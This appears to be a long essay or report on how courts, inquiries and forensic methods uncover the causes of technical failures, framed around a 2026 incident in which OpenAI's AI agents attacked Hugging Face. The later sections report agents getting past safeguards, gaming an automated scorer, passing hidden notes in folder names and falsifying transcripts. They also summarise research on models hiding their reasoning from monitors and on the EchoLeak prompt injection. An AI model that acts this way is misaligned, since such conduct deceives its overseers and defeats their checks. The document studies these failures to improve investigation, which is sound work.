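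Congress could do more, and the effect would depend on the wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a statute that barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on certain medical devices. It held that "requirements" included duties under ordinary tort law as well as state regulations, so an injured patient could not sue over a device that federal officials had approved. A federal AI statute with similar wording might block a public-nuisance claim about how a developer tests its models. The FRONTIER Act would leave general state laws in force, but OpenAI could still argue that a court order dictating its test procedures amounted to state regulation of AI.

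Congress could also take away the states' power to issue subpoenas but let them keep suing. This has already happened in banking. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for information about possible racial discrimination in their lending, and made clear that he would issue subpoenas if they refused. Federal law reserves routine supervision of national banks largely to federal officials. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the attorney general could sue the banks to enforce state law, but could not demand their records on his own authority and had to file a case first, then seek them through discovery.

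If Congress adopted that arrangement for AI, the claim that outsiders need liability to compel evidence would become largely true for state officials. They could no longer investigate just to find out whether a developer had broken the law. They would need enough facts to file a complaint, which they might not have after a well-concealed failure.

### What result in California would settle the point

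The discovery that Ho anticipates could start soon. In a California state court, a plaintiff can normally request documents ten days after serving the complaint, without waiting for a ruling on whether the claims are valid, although the judge can postpone discovery. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that nuisance law does not cover an internal test, or that the statements the state calls misleading were vague or true.

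Supporters of liability would have a strong example if discovery produced important internal records that OpenAI had withheld from investigators, such as messages showing that managers understood in May what the agents were doing and carried on. The example would be stronger if a judge had refused to enforce the state's subpoena for those records. Otherwise, critics could reply that the state would have obtained them by asking a court to enforce the subpoena.

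If a judge instead enforced the subpoena and OpenAI then produced the messages, the investigative power would have been enough to get them, and the nuisance claim would matter mainly as a way to make the evidence public. If the claim were dismissed before discovery, that would show a gap in the general law. Legislators could fill it by creating a new form of liability or by appointing investigators who can act without a liability claim, but the dismissal would not show which is better. If OpenAI opened its files and they contained no important cause missing from its August report, defenders of voluntary inquiry would have the stronger argument. A settlement would leave these questions unresolved unless it required OpenAI to publish the records.

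Existing law will face a harder test if the state asks to examine the unreleased model that drove most of the attack. California and federal discovery rules both allow such a request, but OpenAI could object that reactivating the model would be dangerous. If the judge let the state's experts run the model under controlled conditions and compare its checkpoints, the state would obtain evidence through an ordinary civil case that the reviewers OpenAI invited never had.

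## What compelled evidence revealed in earlier technical failures

No court is publicly known to have ordered an AI developer to hand over its training records after an accident. Courts and officials have obtained comparable records after other technical failures. Civil litigation produced technical evidence about Toyota's throttle, the UK Post Office's accounting system and a fatal Tesla crash. Accident investigators, Congress and prosecutors examined the Boeing 737 MAX. Investigators of a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft and of the origin of COVID-19 could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and both inquiries left a central question unanswered.

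### Toyota's throttle software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after drivers reported sudden acceleration that they could not stop. The company blamed sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator. Many owners suspected the electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the throttle opens based on the pedal's position. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to examine it, and NASA's engineers read Toyota's source code.

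In February 2011, after ten months, NHTSA and NASA reported no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went further, declaring that there was no electronic cause, "period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. NASA's engineers were more cautious, writing that nobody could prove such a complex system incapable of failing, and that the absence of proof of a fault did not vindicate it. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that works with plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to find out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

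Lawyers who were suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, an expert on the software that runs inside machines. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes how he led a team of seven engineers who began to review the code in January 2012. Their findings reached a jury in October 2013, in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped up as she left a highway in Oklahoma in September 2007, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger. Of several hundred such cases, this was the first in which a jury heard software experts testify extensively about the source code, according to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013).

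The experts described poor engineering. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that the code had more than 10,000 global variables, values that any part of a program can change. He thought five or ten would have been acceptable. Toyota's engineers had not reviewed one another's code, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), and the company had never checked the code of a second processor meant to catch the main processor's mistakes. Its executives had nevertheless assured Congress that the engine software could not be at fault.

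Barr also had to connect these faults to the crash. The main processor ran several tasks, and its memory held one bit for each task showing whether it was running. One task, known publicly only as Task X, read the accelerator pedal and set the throttle. If a software bug or a stray electrical event changed its bit, Task X would stop and the throttle could stay open. Barr told the jury that this had more likely than not happened in Bookout's car.

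The second processor had a safeguard that should have detected this kind of failure and closed the throttle to idle about 200 milliseconds after the driver pressed or released the brake. Barr argued that the safeguard had gaps, because a driver already braking when the task stopped running would not trigger it until she released the brake. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), he relied partly on tests with a dynamometer, a machine that runs a car's wheels in place. Such tests can show that a car could lose throttle control this way, but not that Bookout's did, and by Barr's account the failure might leave no trace.

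David Cummings, a software engineer who studied the trial record for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), called the theory of causation "not credible". He found no trial evidence supporting the sequence of events it required. In his view, the jurors heard about real problems in the software and an expert's opinion that these had probably caused the accident, but nothing that credibly connected the problems to the accident. Cummings had not seen the source code, and several carmakers hired his company after he reviewed the trial.

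The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. It also found reckless disregard, which allowed punitive damages, but Toyota settled for an undisclosed amount before the jury could set them, according to a copy of Barr's account posted by Benjaminson (2014). Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over another fatal Camry crash after a ten-week trial, according to the law firm Bowman and Brooke. The verdicts are compatible because the Los Angeles plaintiffs relied mainly on the lack of a system that lets the brake override the accelerator. But they mean the litigation never resolved whether Toyota's software made cars accelerate.

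### The Post Office's error log

Around 2000 the UK Post Office gave its branches an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu built and ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran the branches cover it, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. The Post Office insisted throughout that the system was reliable.

English courts could have ordered disclosure of Horizon's faults at any time in those years, but this power helped almost nobody. In the High Court, Lee Castleton disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 without a lawyer. He lost in 2007 and had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000 as well. In 2010, before the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress accused of theft, her lawyers asked for records of errors in the system. They did not get the material that would have helped her, and she went to prison while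 pregnant.

A group led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office in 2016 with money from a commercial litigation funder, and eventually had 555 claimants. They asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which its engineers recorded faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then said it was irrelevant, then said it belonged to Fujitsu, and finally gave the claimants access. The High Court (2019) allowed each side one IT expert, and the claimants' expert used the log and a much larger set of incident reports to trace individual bugs.

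In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. Bugs had created false shortfalls, and Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. He examined the bugs one by one in the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019). Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who included barristers for the claimants, wrote in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the main lesson was that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful expert evidence.

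The Post Office had agreed days earlier to settle the whole case for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. Fraser therefore never had to decide which claimants' shortfalls came from bugs, or establish who at the Post Office had known about the bugs and when.

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, took up those questions in a public inquiry. It began in 2020 without compulsory powers, which the government granted in June 2021 under the Inquiries Act 2005. An inquiry under that Act can compel documents and testimony but cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. The Post Office gave up its legal privilege for the inquiry, so Williams's team could question executives and lawyers about the advice they had received. That advice included a barrister's 2013 warning that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The inquiry broadcast its hearings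 and published the documents online. Compulsory powers did not guarantee a complete record, and in 2023 Williams had to postpone a key witness's testimony because the Post Office had produced thousands of documents late.

The inquiry is good evidence that investigators who cannot assign liability can learn more about management than a court does. But it started from Fraser's judgment, and the government might never have set it up if the claimants had lost. The first volume of Williams's report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and leaves the causes for later.

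### The crash data Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla in 2021 and asked for data about the crash. Tesla said it could not find the data.

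The plaintiffs took a forensic copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer to greentheonly, a hacker known online for recovering data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. The file showed that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers. Tesla then located its own copy and said it had made an honest mistake, but the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek.

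Koopman, who also follows Tesla litigation, described another source of evidence in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), a small memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the day someone bought the car. He advised lawyers to make sure nobody touches the computer after a serious crash. The plaintiffs could correct Tesla because part of the evidence was in a wrecked car outside Tesla's control. The victim of an AI agent would rarely have such evidence.

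On 1 August 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It was the first US verdict against Tesla in a wrongful-death case tied directly to Autopilot, according to the defence law firm WSHB's analysis, *Benavides v. Tesla*. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 because the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and several business groups asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict. The case was pending that summer.

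The recovered data helped establish what the car did, but most of the remaining dispute is about responsibility. Tesla says McGee was solely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's automatic speed control. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) argues that the law should not require a carmaker to adopt safety features that are not standard. Even a perfect record of the crash could not show whether Tesla owed other road users a safer design.

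### Three inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

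Accident investigators had the flight recorders, the wreckage, and technical help from Boeing and the NTSB. Indonesia's investigators published their final report within a year of the Lion Air crash. They traced the crash to a badly calibrated replacement sensor, MCAS's dependence on that one sensor, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Ethiopia's investigators didn't publish their final report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash until December 2022, and American and French investigators disputed parts of it. The Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault for the bad sensor reading. The Americans and French thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor, and that the report said too little about the crew's actions.

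The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated why Boeing had accepted this design. Over 18 months it collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. It could have issued subpoenas, but it got most of the pages by asking. The records showed that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Notes from 2013 showed that staff worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, regulators might demand more testing and pilot training.

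Federal prosecutors obtained some of the most revealing messages before the FAA did. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, told a colleague in 2016 that MCAS was behaving wildly in a simulator and that he had unknowingly misled regulators. Boeing gave these messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, before the second crash. The FAA, which had to decide whether the aircraft was safe to fly, did not receive them until October.

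The prosecutors' conclusions were narrower than those of Congress. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid trial on a fraud charge, and the agreed statement of facts focused on what two pilots had told the FAA. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, in 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, so the company was never tried on it.

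Families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims could have used civil discovery to learn more about Boeing's managers. But in November 2021, Boeing admitted liability for the crash, and the families agreed not to seek punitive damages. The trials since then have been about how much Boeing owes.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They forged the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Biden administration asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, to investigate. The Board had no power to compel evidence, but Microsoft cooperated fully, according to the Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

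The Board could explain how the stolen key worked. It should have opened only consumer accounts, but it also opened business accounts because Microsoft had not properly updated the software meant to tell consumer and business keys apart. The key was also seven years old. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

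Nobody could explain how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records the contents of a computer's memory when it crashes. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November, but corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked when it would.

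A subpoena would probably not have solved the theft, because Microsoft had no logs showing how the key left its systems. It normally kept logs for 30 days, so even when the intrusion began is uncertain. The State Department had noticed the hackers only because it paid extra for a more detailed log of who was reading its email. Inspectors with a right of entry could have searched Microsoft's systems themselves. This would have made the company's claim that it had no records more convincing, but it would not have explained the theft if there were none.

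### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were in the early stages of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. A former member told Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that successors would probably have to start over with little more than interview notes. The administration kept the executive order that created the Board, and a senior official said the Board would return "at the right time", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*.

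Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, noted that by September 2025 the administration had still appointed nobody to the Board. Greene, who led the team that designed the Board and later served on it, would give it a limited power to compel cooperation, subject to approval by officials outside the Board. He expects that companies would then rarely force it to use that power. He also recalls that during the Salt Typhoon response, companies worried that the federal cybersecurity agency that housed the Board might pass on what they told it. They were more comfortable sharing sensitive information with agencies that conduct criminal investigations. Fear of public criticism in a no-blame report may therefore silence companies too.

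The Board was easy to shut down because it rested on an executive order. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) had recommended that Congress establish the Board in law, partly to protect it from politics. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The new board would have subpoena power, study near misses and publish its findings, but would not regulate anyone.

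### The origin of COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask governments for data but cannot make them provide it. In 2021 it appointed 27 scientists to advise on where new diseases come from, including COVID-19. They concluded in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that most of the available evidence supports natural spread from animals to people. They could not determine when, where or how that happened, or rule out a laboratory accident.

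WHO had asked China several times for the health records of laboratory staff in Wuhan and for documents about safety procedures there, but had not received them. The scientists also had no original raw data from any other source. They wrote that they could not assess whether a research accident had caused the first infections without information about the laboratories' work. In a Nature article reposted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members repeated that they could not be certain without further information.

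A power to compel evidence might not have settled how the pandemic began. The scientists also wanted to know where traders at a Wuhan market had obtained their live animals, and investigators can no longer test animals sold or killed in 2019. Liability has not helped either. In March 2025 a US judge ordered China to pay Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic. China had not defended the case, so Missouri won without getting any laboratory records.

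| Case | Power used | New evidence | Did investigators establish the cause? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Federal safety study, then civil discovery | Detailed faults in the throttle software | They found serious weaknesses, but experts dispute that these caused the crash | Ten months for NASA; six years from the *Bookout* crash to the verdict |
| Post Office Horizon | Civil disclosure, then a statutory inquiry | Fujitsu's error log and incident reports; later, legal advice and executives' testimony | Yes, for false shortfalls in general; the court did not decide each branch's case | Over three years from the claim to the judgment, and nearly 20 from Horizon's introduction |
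| Tesla | Civil discovery, plus a hacker's analysis of the car's computer | Crash data that Tesla had said it could not find | Largely, for what the car did; Tesla still contests its responsibility | Over six years from the crash to the verdict |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Accident investigation, congressional inquiry and criminal investigation | Flight data, design and certification records, staff messages | Yes, for the role of MCAS; investigators disagree about the sensor and the crew in the second crash | One year for the Lion Air report; nearly two from that crash to the House report |
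| Microsoft | None; the company cooperated | Failures in managing keys, and an admission that Microsoft's public explanation was wrong | They explained how the key worked but not how the hackers got it | Nine months from discovery to the report |
| COVID-19 | None; WHO made requests to governments | A review of mostly published research | No | Five and a half years from the first known cases to the report |

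### What the comparison can support

The six cases in the table are famous, so they can't establish that investigators find causes when they can compel evidence and fail when they cannot. People remember Horizon because the claimants' lawyers eventually found something, while the many lawsuits in which discovery produced piles of documents but no explanation attract little attention. To test the pattern, researchers would need a sample of failures chosen before anyone knew how the investigations ended, and no such sample exists for AI.

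A company may explain a failure without being compelled to, as CrowdStrike did within weeks of its faulty update. Even full investigative powers may not establish every part of the cause. The NTSB used its full powers for four years to investigate TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, and recovered most of the aircraft. It concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank, probably because of a short circuit, but could not determine the source of the spark with certainty.

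Compulsion alone does not easily explain what the plaintiffs' experts reported about Toyota's code, because NASA's engineers had read the code before they did. The lawsuits gave a second team more time, and its members were paid to look for faults. Those conditions can make experts more persistent than a government reviewer, or too ready to blame the defendant, and Barr and Cummings would disagree about which happened in *Bookout*.

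These cases better support a narrower claim, that outsiders with access to records often catch a company's mistakes and false statements. The Post Office had denied that anyone could secretly alter branch accounts. Tesla had said it could not find the crash data. Toyota admitted in a 2014 criminal settlement that it had misled the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. A legal demand is not always necessary. Microsoft publicly corrected its mistaken account of the key without one, though only after an official body had pressed it for months.

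### Enough proof to win

A plaintiff in a civil case must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. If jurors think there is a 55% chance that a software fault caused a crash, they should find for the plaintiff, and they normally don't have to explain their reasoning. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash couldn't accept a 45% chance of having fixed the wrong thing, and needs to know which fault it was, what triggered it, and whether a repair will work.

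Lawyers distinguish general causation, where something can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, where it caused the harm in question. In two of the software cases, compelled evidence did more to establish general causation. Barr could show how a Camry might lose control of its throttle, and Fraser could find that Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. Establishing what happened in one car or one branch required records of that event, and those records might never have existed. Evidence of general causation can still be very useful for prevention, because a company can repair a dangerous fault without knowing which past accidents it caused.

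The legal claim also determines how far the inquiry goes. Fraser made only the findings he needed to answer the parties' questions about Horizon. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so Forkner's acquittal reveals very little about why Boeing designed MCAS as it did. An accident board can list several contributing factors without deciding which would be enough for liability. The NTSB can also reconsider its conclusions if someone presents new evidence, whereas courts rarely reopen a final judgment.

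### How compelled evidence stays hidden

Even when litigation uncovers the cause of a failure, a protective order may keep that information from people who could use it. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld such an order against a newspaper that wanted to publish what it had learned through discovery as a defendant. The Court reasoned that the newspaper had the information only because the rules of discovery gave it access, and that the pretrial exchange of evidence has never been a public part of a case.

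Barr's team examined Toyota's code in a secure room, and the public has not seen his full report, which is more than 750 pages long. Even the real name of Task X is secret. Cummings had to assess the theory from redacted testimony and slides, and engineers at other carmakers could not check whether their own software had the same weakness. Courts often have good reasons to issue protective orders, such as guarding trade secrets or keeping criminals from exploiting a flaw. An AI developer would have both reasons to ask for one, since a detailed account of how its agents escaped could help someone else's agents escape.

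A settlement usually means that no judge will release the evidence at trial. Plaintiffs may want secrecy too. The New York Times reported in 2001 that injury lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed a pattern of failures in Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers by 1996 but did not tell federal regulators for four years. They feared that an investigation that found no defect would damage their lawsuits. Most of the deaths that regulators later linked to the tyres happened after 1996. A 1990 Florida statute forbids courts to conceal information about a public hazard, but most states have nothing as strong.

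Grand jury secrecy is stricter. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbids jurors, prosecutors and court staff to reveal what happens before a grand jury, although witnesses may usually describe their own testimony. Secrecy protects witnesses from pressure and protects the reputations of people the jury decides not to charge. In *McKeever v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court held that judges cannot release grand jury records for reasons the rule does not list, even to a historian studying a case more than 60 years old.

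Other officials can have trouble getting grand jury evidence too. In *United States v. Baggot* (1983), the Internal Revenue Service wanted it to work out how much tax a man owed. The Supreme Court refused because the rule allows disclosure for a judicial proceeding, and a tax audit is not one. A board that investigated AI accidents would probably fail for the same reason, since its purpose would be to prevent accidents, not to prepare a court case.

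The board could still demand the developer's copies of the logs and messages, because the secrecy rule does not bind the company that handed them over. But it would have to work out for itself which records mattered and conduct its own interviews. If officers had seized the only surviving copy of a checkpoint, the board would need the prosecutors' cooperation to examine it.

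## Whether the cause can be recovered from the evidence

If a developer gave investigators everything they asked for and let them run its models, the investigators could probably work out what the system did and how it got past the safeguards. They would have much more trouble explaining why training produced a model that behaved that way, because researchers have only begun to develop methods for answering that question.

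### What investigators can learn at each level of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a procedure for examining an AI system after an incident, with steps that depend on how much of the system investigators can access. With full (white-box) access, they have the model's parameters, checkpoints, training data and training settings. With partial (grey-box) access, they have records of the system in use, such as logs, instructions and the agent's tool use, but not the model itself. With output-only (black-box) access, they have only the system's inputs and outputs and the timing of each.

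The paper follows an invented case in which a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have planted bad examples in the training data, corrupted a document the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in a message it read. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be the cause.

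The firm can collect its own logs, instructions, documents and transaction checks. The model's developer can add the parameters and training data. A regulator starts with reported outputs and has to ask for the rest.

Investigators preserve evidence by computing hashes of files that don't change, such as checkpoints, and taking dated snapshots of those that do, such as the assistant's documents. The regulator can save only transcripts and the name of the model version, so when it later learns that the developer has updated the model, it can't prove that the model it can test is the one that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide that proof through "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an output to the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it.

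The developer links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which narrows the possible causes. The regulator builds a model that imitates the original and uses it to show that the harm was systematic, but can't tell whether the harm came from the original model or from its inputs. The paper rates the three conclusions as high, medium and low confidence.

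These ratings come from a fictional case, and the paper gives no success rates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the procedure across real investigations. They also warn that the techniques available with full access can indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it.

The Hugging Face attack gives their ranking some support. Fortune (2026) reports that an employee who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping what it could do. That may describe the behaviour well, but the agents' interest in the scorer became clear only from their transcripts and messages.

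### Securing the most perishable evidence first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime try to copy a machine's memory before its disks, because the memory disappears when someone switches the machine off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence in the same way, from the most perishable to the most durable:

1. the memory of the AI chips, which the next request may overwrite
2. the full text the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents
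3. network traffic and tool requests in transit
4. the memory of the computers running the agent software
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the collection of documents the system consults
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its own stored notes
8. checkpoints
9. training data and records of how the developer made the model

Investigators should start with the most perishable evidence they can still reach, even if more durable evidence would be more useful. They can rarely recover the first three items unless the developer was already recording them. Checkpoints and training data are often the most useful for finding the cause, but usually only the developer has them.

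OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, far too late to copy the chips' memory. The transcripts survived because OpenAI's systems had saved them, and the message board because the agents had written it into folder names on a software server. Even durable evidence took time to find. OpenAI reports that it had locked away the parameters of the models concerned by 23 July, but did not identify and shut down another checkpoint from the same family until 29 July.

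### What developers would have to record

Ezell and colleagues identify the records that investigators could use to test for each kind of cause. They recommend that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent, because the fault may lie outside the model. For example, the software that passes results to the model might have cut off an error message. Each entry should include a timestamp, a version number and anonymised identifiers for the user and session.

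Developers should also keep a change log for each model version, covering the training data, feedback and training methods used to produce it. They should record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Investigators also need the original settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) to rerun an incident.

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, shows what outsiders cannot learn without these records. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Labelling outside text more clearly might fix the first fault but would not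 fix the second.

Logs contain private information and cost money to store, so developers cannot keep everything forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and store logs longer for riskier uses such as financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which in May 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing, so investigators would depend on whatever the customer had kept.

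### What a 30-day deletion rule would have destroyed

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026. Knowles (2026), in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, reported the states' preservation letter on 4 August, 22 days later. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August, 42 days after the attack ended, with a deadline of 14 September, day 63. He requested safety protocols and records of model behaviour, among other things, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

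Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position deleted logs after 30 days unless it chose to preserve them. This is not OpenAI's actual policy. Under this rule, unpreserved logs from 13 July would be gone by 12 August.

| Date | Event | Days after the attack | Logs already deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 7 | Up to 20 June |
| 4 August | Press reports the preservation letter | 22 | Up to 5 July |
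| 12 August | The last logs of the attack expire | 30 | Up to 13 July |
| 24 August | Alabama announces its subpoena | 42 | Up to 25 July |
| 14 September | Alabama's deadline | 63 | Up to 15 August |

Alabama's subpoena would have come 12 days too late to preserve any log of the attack. If the developer had stopped deleting logs on 4 August, it would have saved the logs of the attack but would already have lost those from late June, when agents first gained administrator access to the software server. Even a company that stopped deleting logs on 20 July would have lost those from May, when agents began leaving notes for one another during training.

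Training that contributes to an accident may take place months earlier, so training logs need to be kept longer than a monitoring team might keep its alerts. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Under a similar rule for training runs, OpenAI would have had to keep its May logs until at least November. It evidently did keep useful records, since it described the May runs in detail in August.

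A court can order a company to stop deleting records, as one did with ChatGPT's logs, but usually only after someone has sued. US officials can act faster when the data is on rented computers. Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), they can require a cloud host, without a judge's approval, to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or other order. A similar power over developers' own logs would let officials save the evidence before deciding whether they had grounds to read it.

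### Running the incident again

Investigators who have the model can give it the same input again, but it may respond differently. Models normally choose each word partly at random. Some variation remains even without that randomness, because servers process several requests together, and the number of requests affects how the computer rounds its calculations.

Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different responses. After he rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests being processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. A developer can therefore make a response exactly repeatable, but only if it sets up its servers this way before the incident, which slows them somewhat.

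An attack lasting several days is harder to repeat, because each action depends on how other computers replied. Investigators can give the agent the recorded replies up to a chosen moment and rerun it many times to see what it does next. If it attacked in 60 of 100 reruns, for example, but in only five of 100 after they removed one message, that message probably contributed to the attack. They still could not be certain that the original attack depended on it.

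Investigators also have to test the right model, which is difficult if the developer has updated or deleted it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of Meta's Llama models on 31 commercial services with those of the versions Meta released, and found measurable differences on 11 of the services. An investigator who relies on a model's name could easily test the wrong one.

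Agents may also tamper with the record, as some did in July. Wijk and colleagues describe a transcript in which an agent appeared to run a command that should have made the computer wait, but the result came back at once with the word "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications they saw were tests that a reader could easily notice. Agents also changed some logs they had access to, but the reviewers saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts. Developers can reduce this risk by storing logs where agents have no permission to write.

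### Whether to believe a model's stated reasoning

Written reasoning was the best evidence of motive in the Hugging Face attack, but a model's reasoning may leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn reward by cheating, it learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks it mentioned the cheat in less than 2% of cases.

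OpenAI researchers got more encouraging results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). They used one model to catch another cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. The difficulty of the tasks may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a complicated cheat usually takes planning, much of which appears in the text. The July attack took days to develop, so its transcripts are probably more informative than the experiments with hints suggest.

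When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Investigators therefore need to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the reasoning during training, and they cannot learn that from the transcripts.

### Linking behaviour to training

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest test of whether investigators can trace a model's behaviour to its training, as METR wants them to. Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever the automated scorers used in training rated highly, even odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find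 it.

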